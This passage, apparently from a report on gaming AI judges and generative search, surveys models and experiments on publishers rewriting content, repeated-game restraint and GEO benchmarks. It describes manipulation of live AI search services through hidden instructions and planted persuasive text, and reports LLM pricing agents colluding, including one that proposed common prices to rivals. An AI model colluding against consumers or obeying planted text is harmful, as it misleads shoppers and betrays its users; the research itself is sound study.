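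Gaming attracts engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators use as much of it as users will tolerate. To use more, they have to compensate users with quality. For example, an item with 1.5 units of gaming needs 0.5 units of quality, and one with 2 units of gaming needs 1. Gaming and quality therefore rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance, as long as gaming takes some effort. When users' tolerances differ, the proof covers only items aimed at the same kind of user.

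They looked for the same pattern in survey data on the tweets that 1,730 people saw at the top of their Twitter feeds. They measured gaming by how angry the author seemed to the reader, and quality by the number of users who had marked the tweet as a favorite. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the feeds that Twitter had ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological feeds. The data fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because favorites are themselves a form of engagement and angry tweets may collect them for being angry.

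The model has odder consequences for users. With two creators, its formulas give these averages for the content that users see:

| | Quality | Gaming | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform rewards quality alone** | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| **Platform recommends at random** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Platform rewards engagement, gaming is free** | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| **Platform rewards engagement, gaming costs half as much as quality** | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

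When gaming takes more resources, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators still have to game to compete and have fewer resources left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality falls this way whenever users are alike and find effortless content acceptable or nearly so. They suggest that a platform might improve quality by publishing how it ranks content, since creators would no longer have to spend money finding out.

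In this example, however, users don't benefit from that quality. When gaming is hard, quality is much lower, but users are slightly better off, with a benefit of 0.08 instead of zero. They are far better off with random recommendations, which give creators no reason to do more than the minimum. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendations serve users better than engagement ranking whenever users are alike and get some benefit from content that takes no effort to make. If users differ in their tolerance for gaming, either system can serve them better.

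Rewarding creators for engagement can reduce engagement. If users vary enough in what they tolerate, creators aim at narrow groups, each worth too little to justify much investment in quality. The platform may then get more engagement by rewarding quality directly, if it can measure quality.

An AI judge would create similar incentives if persuasive tricks raised its scores and also annoyed users. But in the model, users can tell how good an item is, and how much gaming it contains, before they accept it. A shopper can't do that when a camera listing cites a made-up laboratory test. The seller loses no customers by lying and has no reason to make up for it with a better camera, so gaming need not come with higher quality.

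### Publishers who chase the answer

Search engines have traditionally ranked pages by how likely each is to be relevant, which makes sense if the pages don't change. In *A game theoretic analysis of the adversarial retrieval setting* (2017), Ran Ben Basat, Moshe Tennenholtz and Oren Kurland proved that this order may no longer be best when authors rewrite their pages to rank higher. In some cases, users do better if the search engine adds randomness to the ranking.

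Generative engines complicate this because they write their own answers, partly from material the authors supply. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who compete for credit in such answers. It represents each document, the user's question and the engine's answer as points in space, much as language models represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together.

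Each publisher starts with an original document, which expresses what it really wants to publish, and can move away from it at a cost. Its utility is

attribution − λ × distance from its original document.

Attribution is the publisher's share of the credit, which can be thought of as its chance of being the top citation. The number λ sets how much publishers mind distorting their message. Distance here means squared distance, so large departures carry a disproportionately larger penalty than small ones.

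The engine takes the k documents closest to the question and averages them. It then mixes this average with its own knowledge, which is another point:

answer = α × average of the k documents + (1 − α) × the engine's own knowledge.

It then credits documents according to how close they are to the answer rather than to the question. A publisher that edits its document may therefore also change the answer, and so change how much credit its rivals get.

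Dekel and colleagues compare three rules for dividing the credit. Under winner-takes-all, the closest document gets everything, and ties split it equally. The softmax rule, which is common in machine learning, gives each document a share in proportion to e to the power of (−β × distance), where a higher β favors the closest document more strongly. The linear rule starts from equal shares and adjusts each one in proportion to how much closer the document is than its rivals are on average. For three documents at distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 from the answer, the shares are:

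| Distance from the answer | Winner-takes-all | Softmax (β = 1) | Linear (steepest version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 38% | 40% |
| **0.1** | 0% | 34% | 35% |
| **0.3** | 0% | 28% | 25% |

The researchers ask whether publishers ever stop rewriting and reach an equilibrium. They assume only that one publisher at a time makes a change that benefits it, though not necessarily the best change available.

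Under winner-takes-all, publishers may keep revising their documents forever. Suppose that three publishers all have their original documents at 0.5 on a line, that their current documents are at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and that the answer is the average of the current three. The publisher at 0.5 moves to 0.65, halfway between its rivals. The average is now also 0.65, so this publisher gets all the credit. The publisher at 0.6 then takes all the credit by moving to 0.675, halfway between the other two. The third responds by moving to 0.6625, and the cycle continues. The documents become almost identical, but whoever moves still takes the whole reward. Three identical documents would be an equilibrium, with a third of the credit each, but this sequence never reaches it. In other cases under the same rule, no equilibrium exists.

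Softmax removes these sudden jumps in credit, but it does not guarantee that authors will stop rewriting. A high β makes the rule resemble winner-takes-all, and Dekel and colleagues prove that if β is high enough, some cases allow an endless series of profitable changes.

The linear rule does guarantee that publishers eventually stop changing their documents, but only if the answer draws on every document. In that case, whenever a publisher changes its document, a single quantity that game theorists call a potential rises by exactly as much as that publisher gains. Because the potential has a maximum, publishers who make only changes that gain them at least some fixed amount, however small, must eventually stop.

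The guarantee disappears if the engine uses only some of the documents. A small edit can then push a document into or out of the selected group, which changes the answer abruptly. Dekel and colleagues construct a case with three publishers, two of whose documents feed the answer, in which eight profitable changes in a row return the publishers to their original documents. Search engines on the open web have to select documents because they can't use every page, so the guarantee fits a narrow subject with a few known publishers much better.

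### Stable systems that serve users worse

Cases built for a proof may be rare, so Dekel and colleagues also simulated the process. They ran each setting 500 times for up to 1,000 steps, with five publishers, random questions and random original documents. When the engine used all five documents for its answer, the publishers always reached an equilibrium under the softmax and linear rules, and did so faster under softmax. They rarely reached one under winner-takes-all. When the engine used fewer documents, they reached one less often under the softmax and linear rules too.

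The softmax result partly reflects how little the simulations reward publishers for moving closer to the answer. With β set to 1 and distances never exceeding 1, even the most distant document possible gets more than a third as much credit as an exact match. The researchers report similar findings with other settings, but they also prove that a high enough β can keep publishers rewriting.

Stability did not make the systems better for users. Dekel and colleagues measured how close the answer was to the question and how close the credited documents were to the answer. Winner-takes-all usually did better than the other two rules on both measures, although the publishers almost never settled. It did worse on closeness to the question when the answer depended entirely on the publishers' documents. Publishers fared worst under winner-takes-all because they had to distort their documents most.

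Using more documents involved a similar trade-off. Answers became more relevant when the engine used two documents instead of one, but less relevant as it added more, because the extra documents had less to do with the question. The linear rule guarantees that publishers stop rewriting only if the engine uses every document, so a provider would have to give up some relevance to get that guarantee.

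Winner-takes-all did best when publishers' welfare had little weight, the linear rule when the weights were more balanced, and softmax when publishers' welfare had a lot of weight.

Strong rewards help users in these simulations and hurt them in the muddled-information example because adaptation has different effects in the two models. In Dekel and colleagues' model, a document that moves closer to the answer is more relevant by definition, so competition improves what users see. In the muddled-information example, the same kind of effort changes only the score. A real publisher that rewrites a page to match likely answers may be making it more relevant or only changing its score.

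### What a point in space leaves out

The simulations contain no text. A true listing and a false one with the same wording would occupy the same point, get the same credit and add equally to the measure of user welfare. The model therefore can't show whether competition makes content more or less truthful.

Averaging also poorly represents how a language model uses its sources. If one page gives a camera's battery life as 300 shots and another as 900, the average is 600, which appears on neither page. A real engine might repeat either number, report the disagreement or leave out battery life. An author who knows which of these the engine tends to do can use that knowledge in ways that can't be represented as movement through space.

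The muddled-information model can include lies as a form of gaming, but it measures only the harm they do to the judge's estimate of quality. If a false claim lifts a camera from fifth place to fourth, the only harm in the model is that the camera ranks one place too high. A shopper who relies on a false claim that a battery is safe to charge overnight may suffer much greater harm, even if the ranking is right.

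All these models also assume that authors know the scoring rule, or can at least tell which changes would benefit them. Real authors mostly have to guess from the pages the judge seems to favor, and they may copy features that made no difference. The models also leave the most important quantities open, such as how closely product quality is related to skill at gaming the judge. With stakes of 4, quality explains 57% of the variation in scores if the best gamers sell the best products, and none of it if they tend to sell the worst. Only data on real authors can show which case is closer to the truth in a given market.

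## When rivals hold back and when they collude

The ten camera sellers in the earlier example all used the trick because each of them gained from it on any given day. But they compete with the same rivals every day, which gives them a reason to hold back. A seller who starts using the trick can expect the others to copy it, which ends the gain for good. The fear of being copied can also stop sellers from cutting prices, which is bad for shoppers.

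### How patient rivals have to be

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma:

- T, the temptation, is what a party earns by defecting alone.
- R, the reward, is what each party earns when nobody defects.
- P, the punishment, is what each earns when all defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a party earns by holding back while others defect.

T is the highest, followed by R, P and S. Suppose all rivals hold back until one of them games the judge, after which they all game it forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether the threat deters gaming depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a dollar arriving one round later. Sellers have a low δ if they are impatient or doubt they will be in business next round.

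A seller who always holds back earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − δ). A seller who games the judge earns T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP / (1 − δ). Holding back pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6.

For the camera sellers, T was $95 a day, R was $20 and P was $15, so δ must be at least 75/80, or about 0.94. A round lasts only as long as rivals take to notice and respond, so this threshold is easier to meet when they respond quickly. A seller who values next year's money at 90% of this year's would hold back if rivals responded within about seven months. If the seller also saw a 30% chance each year of leaving the market, rivals would have to respond within about seven weeks.

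Patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every seller expects the others to game the judge, gaming it is still each one's best choice.

### Attacks on AI search as a repeated game

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) applies this reasoning to two authors who sell interchangeable products and share a market. In each round, either can attack by planting text that manipulates the engine's ranking. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability q. A lone successful attacker takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the authors split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because the answers are worse and users trust them less.

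If the market is worth 1 per round, the payoffs are:

- R = ½
- T = ½ + q/2 − c
- P = ½ − (1 − β)q²/2 − c
- S = ½ − q/2

Under a grim trigger, the authors hold back if

δ ≥ (q − 2c) / (q + (1 − β)q²).

Suppose the market is worth $100 a round, an attack costs $5 and works half the time, and the market shrinks to $40 if both rivals' attacks succeed. Each rival then expects to earn $50 if both hold back (R), $70 if it alone attacks (T), $37.50 if both attack (P) and $25 if only the other attacks (S). For both to keep holding back, δ must be at least 0.62.

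Expensive attacks make restraint easier, but real attacks seem to be cheap. Hu cites experiments that used between $15 and $450 of model time. For an author with $100,000 at stake each round, even $450 is less than half a percent of the stake. If attacks were free, the minimum δ in the example would rise to 0.77. It would rise to 0.73 if the $5 were a one-time cost, because an author who had already developed the attack could repeat it for free.

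Better defences should make restraint easier, but in Hu's model a partial defence can make it harder. Less effective attacks are less tempting, but they also make retaliation less frightening, since two attacks rarely succeed together and ruin the market. The table keeps β at 0.4 and shows the minimum δ for restraint:

| How often attacks succeed | Every attack costs $5 | Weaker attacks cost less ($10 × success rate) |
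|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| **50%** | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| **20%** | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| **10%** | Attacking no longer pays | 0.75 |

Authors with a δ of 0.6 who pay $5 per attack hold back if attacks always work, attack if a defence halves the success rate, and hold back again if it cuts the rate to 20%. When weaker attacks cost less, every improvement in the table makes it harder for authors to hold back.

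Hu also finds that limiting the success rate may achieve nothing. With a δ of 0.6 and the costs in the last column, an author does best with an attack that works 28% of the time, so a defence that stops half of all attacks doesn't affect that choice. But this result assumes the rival's retaliation is equally weak. If the rival could retaliate with attacks that worked half the time, the 28% attack would no longer be worthwhile.

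When authors differ, restraint depends on the author with the most to gain from breaking it, such as the one with the cheapest attack or the least patience. Hu also concludes that restraint becomes easier once many authors attack, because they have to share the gains, but this is doubtful. The argument compares joining the attackers with a market in which nobody attacks, which a single author cannot bring about. The formula also gives every attacker a successful attacker's share, so two attackers who each succeed half the time would together expect more than the whole market. If that is corrected and one of ten authors attacks first, the minimum δ in the $5 example rises from 0.62 to 0.89, because a lone attacker can take the shares of nine rivals.

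### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Economists have studied mutual restraint mostly in pricing. They compare prices with two benchmarks: the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of simple learning programs set prices against each other. Each program kept a table of the long-run profit it expected from each price, given both sellers' latest prices, and corrected the table by trial and error. The programs had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through their prices. Their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

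High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then drifted back to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. Programs that had no memory, and so could not retaliate, priced almost competitively.

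The researchers never observed a grim trigger. The programs experimented constantly, so under a grim trigger one of them would soon have set off a permanent price war by accident. Limited retaliation lets collusion resume after such accidents, but it deters less. In Hu's model, if the rival retaliates for only one round, the minimum δ in the $5 example rises from 0.62 to 0.80.

At typical settings, these programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which made them an unlikely threat in real markets. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit, and pairs of them reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that lower prices sell more, but they still charged more than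 the competitive price.

The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds, and when they mentioned price wars, it was nearly always about avoiding them. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers replaced an agent's notes in earlier rounds with a warning about price wars. This raised the agent's prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

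Later work shows that the prices agents set depend heavily on the setup. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs without the reminder about lower prices and in 29% of runs with it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents moved toward competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing plans only periodically.

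Agents that can talk to each other may also collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that the coordination had worked.

### Restraint that helps users

Authors who hold back from gaming an AI judge help its users, whereas sellers who hold back from cutting prices harm their customers. Shoppers benefit from lower prices while sellers retaliate against each other in a price war, but they get worse listings if authors retaliate by gaming the judge. The threat of that retaliation therefore protects users only as long as nobody carries it out.

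Restraint can go too far, because sellers who agree to leave their listings alone won't improve them either. Rivals might also avoid competing by dividing the market, as language models that sold several goods did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Publishers who similarly divided up the questions people ask an AI search engine would spend less on competing, but each user would have fewer sources to compare.

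Authors also find it hardest to hold back when the judge's recommendations are worth most. According to Fisher (2025), defenders of pricing software argue that better forecasts may encourage firms to break a price-fixing agreement when they expect high demand. Authors face the same temptation before a holiday. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, and all payoffs triple for one round, the minimum δ needed to sustain restraint in that round rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

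### Coordination against the judge

Authors who interact repeatedly can also work together to game the judge. For example, search engines treat a link from another site as a sign of quality, so groups of site owners agree to link to one another's sites. These link-exchange rings make it look as if independent sites had recommended each member.

Such a ring is easier to sustain than restraint. Suppose that receiving a link is worth $10 a month to a site and giving one costs it $2, perhaps because some visitors leave. Two sites that swap links each gain $8, a site that takes a link without returning it gains $10, and neither gains anything if the swap ends. The minimum δ is therefore (10 − 8) / (10 − 0), or 0.2. Each site can check the other's page at any time and remove its own link if the other cheats. Camera sellers could try to influence an AI assistant in much the same way, by praising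 each other's products in buying guides.

Rivals can also coordinate without dealing with one another if they all hire the same firm. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the shared supplier as the hub and its clients as the spokes. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, targeted the sharing of information. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning that it is a "red flag" to adopt pricing software on the understanding that competitors also use it and that it will help stabilize prices.

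An optimization firm that served all ten camera sellers could end their wasteful race by advising them all to stop. But if each seller pays the firm $5 a day to keep its listing tuned, the firm would lose $50 a day if they followed that advice.

It could also organize a rotation in which a different seller uses the trick each day. That seller would get one of the two daily recommendations, and the other nine would compete for the second. The group would spend $5 a day instead of $50, so each seller would keep $19.50 a day on average instead of $15. But every day, the assistant would recommend one camera only because it was that seller's turn. This scheme is hypothetical, but it works like a cartel whose members take turns winning contracts.

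### Groups that steer an algorithm

In 2023 Moritz Hardt and other researchers set out a theory of algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate the data they supply to a learning program. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) restates the basic setup. A group supplies a share α of a firm's training data and adds a signal to it, such as an unusual phrase in its members' listings, so that the program learns to associate the signal with a result the group wants. The critical mass is the smallest group that can achieve a given level of success.

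That group can be small if the phrase is rare. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives a guarantee that, for a single group and an ideal learning program, simplifies to

success rate ≥ 1 − ξΔ(1 − α) / α.

Here ξ is how often the phrase appears in everyone else's data, and Δ, which is at most 1, is how strongly that data associates the phrase with a different result. If the phrase appears in one of every 1,000 other listings and Δ is 1, a group with 1% of the data is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time, while a group with 0.1% has practically no guarantee.

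*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) shows that when several groups act at once, their signals can interfere with or reinforce one another. A group can also try to make a program ignore a feature, which *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) calls signal erasing. Honest sellers could in principle use this to make a judge ignore an overused phrase about laboratory tests. But the theory concerns data that a program learns from, so it applies to an AI judge only if the provider trains the judge on what authors write. A misleading listing can fool a judge even after its training is complete.

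### Hidden edits, noisy rankings and new entrants

In most of the pricing experiments, a few known sellers could see each other's prices. Authors who write for an AI judge can rarely watch a few known rivals this way. A rival's rewritten listing might also be an attempt to game the judge, an improvement or both, whereas a price cut is easy to recognize. Hu's model assumes that authors always see whether their rivals attacked, which Hu describes as a best case for restraint.

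Suppose instead that rivals have a one-in-ten chance of detecting gaming each round, and that a cheat continues until caught. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.91. False alarms can also end restraint. If each of ten honest sellers has a 1% chance per round of looking like a cheat, a grim trigger will end their restraint after about ten rounds on average.

Rankings would cause many false alarms. Martinez points out that publishers can't see all the pages an engine retrieved or the scores it gave them. Martinez also reviews a study in which Schulte and colleagues followed four engines for 45 days. Of all the sources an engine cited on either of two days, it cited only about 34% to 42% on both, and answers from the same day differed about as much. A publisher that loses a citation therefore has little reason to blame a rival.

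In pricing experiments, AI sellers also colluded less when they had unequal information or when one was impatient. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents built on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 7% when one agent had less access to data on its rival's past prices, and from 22% to 10% when a patient agent was paired with an impatient one.

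The number of sellers also affected prices, though not linearly. Three agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Thousands of authors may compete for a popular search query, and new ones who took no part in any earlier restraint can join at any time. In Garra's experiments, a new seller that set its prices at random reduced prices more than a written warning to the agents or a simulated penalty for overcharging did.

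Measures that protect shoppers from price collusion could therefore also stop rivals from holding back on gaming the judge. Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting the exchange of data between firms and encouraging them to use different algorithms. But authors who want to keep one another from gaming need to see what their rivals are doing. Publishing the edit history of every camera listing would help them do this, but it could also help sellers coordinate prices if the listings included them.

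Restraint seems most plausible in a small field with a few long-established authors who can inspect each other's work. None of these studies documents a real case in which competing authors held back from gaming an AI judge because they feared retaliation. Hu's paper presents a model, and the pricing studies are laboratory experiments. A real case would be hard to recognize, because an author who holds back looks the same as one who doesn't know how to game the judge. Convincing evidence would need to show that authors knew a profitable trick, could see whether their rivals used it, and avoided it for as long as their rivals did.

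## Experiments that vary how many competitors optimize

Most tests of a rewriting method change one document and leave its competitors unchanged. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI shopping agent chose among eight products 200 times, and researchers recorded how often it bought each one. A second model then rewrote one product's description, and the agent chose another 200 times.

This shows what the first seller to rewrite can gain. The extra sales come from seven rivals who never respond, so it doesn't show what would happen if all eight rewrote.

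### The 40% claim

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* and reported the field's best-known result, that rewriting a source could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. According to Martinez, they took 10,000 queries, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each, and had it write answers that cited them. Then they rewrote one of the five sources and measured its share of the answer, giving more weight to text near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, and stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%.

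The five sources' shares always add up to 100%. If all five added quotations and each got 27.2%, the total would be 136%. So the sources could not all keep this gain if they all added quotations, even if the test measured it perfectly.

Martinez, who reviewed 45 studies, has other reasons for rejecting "GEO increases visibility by 40%" as a general claim. The figure is the best result on one measure, and it applies only to pages the model has already received. On the web, a search engine has to find the page first, and a rewrite can make that less likely. Martinez cites SAGEO Arena, a test with its own search step, in which rewriting the main text of pages cut their presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) likewise warns that a gain measured when the engine is given the sources does not predict the result when it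 has to find the page itself.

### Ten methods in six domains

Puerto and colleagues built C-SEO Bench to test whether rewriting works across subjects and when many authors do it. C-SEO stands for conversational search engine optimization, their term for GEO. The benchmark has more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, split between two tasks. In product recommendation, a model reads up to ten descriptions of retail products, video games or books and recommends the best five. In question answering, the model answers from web pages, news articles or the two sides of a debate, and cites its sources.

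Eight of the methods change a document's style or evidence by making it more authoritative, fluent, simple or technical, using rarer words, or adding statistics, citations or quotations. "Content improvement" combines several of these changes. "LLM guidance" puts a short, structured summary before the unchanged original text. The paper's text mentions nine methods, but its results cover ten. GPT-4o mini rewrote the documents, and either GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku acted as the search engine. The researchers measured how many places a document moved up in the order of citations.

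When Puerto and colleagues rewrote only one document, its ranking improved significantly in three of 54 combinations of method and domain. LLM guidance raised retail products by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and content improvement raised retail products by 0.18. No method helped significantly in question answering or with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics lowered debate documents by an average of 0.80 places.

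Even the best method, LLM guidance, did not reliably help individual sellers. It left 61.0% of retail products in the same position, moved 26.2% up and moved 12.8% down.

A document's position in the model's input mattered much more than its wording. Moving a retail product to the most favorable position raised its rank by 2.77 places, nearly eight times the gain from LLM guidance. Since a search engine normally determines the order of documents in the input, Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search optimization still matters.

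The paper plausibly attributes the contrast with the earlier GEO results to the choice of measure, since a model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier. It also argues that the original scores generally fell once adjusted for position, but this is hard to reconcile with the rise from 19.3% to 27.2% on a measure that was adjusted for position.

### What happens to the gain when others join

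The adoption rate is the share of competing authors who use a given method. Puerto and colleagues varied it by applying the same method to one document, then to more, up to all ten. They report results for LLM guidance and content improvement in retail and video games, where rewriting had worked best. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as the adoption rate rose and approached zero at full adoption. Averaged over all adoption rates, LLM guidance still did best.

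Puerto and colleagues call this competition "congested", because each new adopter reduces the earlier adopters' gains, and "zero-sum", because a document can move up only if others move down.

The average gain at full adoption is zero mostly because of how ranks are averaged. When a model ranks ten documents, they always fill places one through ten, so their average place cannot change. Even a method that made every document twice as useful would show an average gain of zero.

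Authors may still be interested in the method when its gain shrinks. Suppose, to simplify, that each document using the method gains 0.04 places for every competing document that doesn't. A lone adopter competing with nine documents that don't use it then gains 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places, as retail products did with LLM guidance.

| Adopters out of ten | Each adopter moves | Each non-adopter moves |
|---|---|---|
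| **1** | up 0.36 | down 0.04 |
| **5** | up 0.20 | down 0.20 |
| **9** | up 0.04 | down 0.36 |
| **10** | 0 | – |

The last author without the method has fallen 0.36 places. Adopting it restores their original position, so they gain as much as the first adopter did. In this example, the incentive to adopt is the same at every adoption rate, although the average gain falls to zero once everyone has adopted.

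Puerto and colleagues averaged the gains over adopters only, so their results don't show what non-adopters lost. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured that loss in *Beyond the Vacuum*. For each of 1,000 queries with five pages, they picked one page and had a model rewrite between none and all of the four competing pages, using a mixture of methods. They scored visibility much as in the original GEO experiment.

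Competition made pages less visible but didn't give their authors much reason to stop rewriting. An untouched page had a visibility score of 20.03 with no optimizing competitors and 17.99 when averaged over all five levels of competition. A page with added statistics fell from 23.08 to 21.65, but its lead over an untouched page grew from 3.05 to 3.66. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers, the lead grew for twelve of the fifteen individual methods. With Meta's Llama 3.3, it barely changed for most of them.

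When all four competitors had rewritten their pages, a page that used any one of these methods scored lower than an unedited page had scored before anyone optimized. Some competitors used stronger methods, so the experiment doesn't quite test what happens when everyone makes the same change.

Sourirajan and colleagues also trained a small model to read the competing pages and choose a combination of methods that would stand out among them. Its rewrites scored 32.62 when no competitors optimized, and lost only 11.4% of that score at the highest level of competition. Only one author had this tool, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if all five used it. An AI grader gave the rewrites 4.90 out of 10 for faithfulness to the original pages, compared with 8.29 for untouched pages. The drop could reflect useful additions as well as invented ones.

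### Zero-sum for whom?

Competition for rank is zero-sum among authors, but it can still help or harm users. If all ten camera sellers change their listings, their average rank stays the same. The assistant may get better at matching cameras to shoppers if the sellers all added an accurate summary, but shoppers get worse advice if the sellers all made up a laboratory test.

In the tool markets that Tang and colleagues built, each buyer chose one tool per question, so the sellers always shared the same number of customers. Yet with one seller model, the buyers ended up choosing little better than at random.

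### Manipulation on live services

Nestaas and colleagues found in 2024 that authors can also lose as a group. They studied manipulation, meaning text designed to make a model favor one product or distrust its rivals. Some of this text gave the model direct instructions in print too faint or small for a person to read, and some only made persuasive claims. The researchers published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, then asked two live services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, about them.

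A page could gain a lot by being the only one to manipulate Bing. When Bing compared invented cameras with real ones from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% of the time with it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. When Bing compared two invented cameras and neither page manipulated it, it recommended both every time. Once one page did, Bing recommended that page's camera about 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending that camera every time, so the advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the other one less often.

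The researchers then used four competing listings and gradually increased the number of manipulators. An honest seller could get more recommendations by joining the manipulators, no matter how many there already were. Yet when many sellers manipulated the service, it recommended all of them less often than when none did.

Such a collective loss is impossible in a ranking with a fixed number of places, but a service that writes free text can recommend several products or none. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers reached through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when given several manipulated pages. The sellers then lose a sale, though this may be better for the shopper than a confident recommendation of whichever page manipulated the model best.

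Nestaas and colleagues saw a similar pattern with plugins, add-on tools that a chatbot chose between by reading their descriptions. They offered GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus a news plugin that claimed to draw on many outlets, along with plugins that each served a single outlet. The models were up to 7.2 times as likely to pick a manipulated plugin as a comparable competitor, and in some cases manipulation raised a plugin's selection rate from zero to over 90%. Wild exaggeration about the plugin or its rivals had this effect even without any instruction to the model, but ordinary praise did not.

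Claude normally picked the neutral plugin. One plugin could change that by manipulating Claude, but when several tried, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or picked none. GPT-4 mostly ignored the neutral plugin. Each of the other plugins gained by manipulating GPT-4, but when several did, GPT-4 picked them less often overall.

Counting manipulated listings can also understate how many sellers benefit. In another test, researchers put text on one page to promote or suppress a news outlet that appeared on other pages. This worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successful cases Bing's answer did not mention the page containing the text. A seller could therefore keep its own listing clean and put the manipulative text on another page.

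The percentages describe the 2024 versions of these services, which have since changed. OpenAI has replaced plugins with GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT, and Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began building more protections into its service. Martinez, writing in July 2026, also notes that the products have changed, but considers the weakness proven. The same attacks may now work better, worse or not at all. Filters that detect hidden commands would still miss the attacks that relied on persuasive claims.

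### A 2026 test with ten brands

The closest recent counterpart is the skincare experiment by Chu and Hou, in which invented brands cited made-up clinical trials to compete with a famous one for a single recommendation. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The results at intermediate adoption rates reveal more than the two extremes:

| Invented brands that cite authority | Famous brand's share of recommendations | Each adopter's share |
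|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | – |
| **1** | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| **3** | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| **6** | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| **9** | 93.8% | 0.7% |

A single invented brand that cited authority won 80.2%. When three did so, each won 15%, less than the 27% or so they would have received by dividing the 80.2% equally, because the models also chose the famous brand more often as the claims became common. The invented brands as a group did best when only one of them cited authority. Claude likewise went back to its usual choice, the neutral news plugin, when several competitors used the same trick.

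The models differed in how quickly they did so. With six adopters, Claude recommended the famous brand 89.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini only 46.9%. With nine, the figures were 99.4% and 96.2%.

Chu and Hou gave all ten products the same specifications, so none of the recommendations could be wrong on the facts supplied. The experiment can measure how brands take recommendations from one another, but not whether shoppers end up with worse products.

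### What a better trial would measure

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the model the competing documents. Even Nestaas and colleagues usually told the live services which website to search, because the invented pages would not otherwise have appeared. In one test without that help, a manipulated note on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well, changed how Bing and Perplexity answered general questions about the laboratory.

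The choice of which documents to give the model can decide the outcome. Chu and Hou ran a small version of their experiment with a search step that passed only five of the ten products to the model. The famous brand's description matched the query poorly, so when nobody optimized, it never reached the model, and its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero. When the search step passed on all ten products, the earlier results returned.

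*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that publishes rewritten product pages on the open web and records how AI search engines rank them, so it includes the real search step. But researchers can't set the adoption rate there, because they don't control the other pages and may not know which ones are already optimized.

Invented products create another problem because a model has no information about them beyond the supplied text. That text probably influences the model more than it would for a well-known camera. Invented products also have no real performance to check a recommendation against. C-SEO Bench used real products and articles, but it measured only their order.

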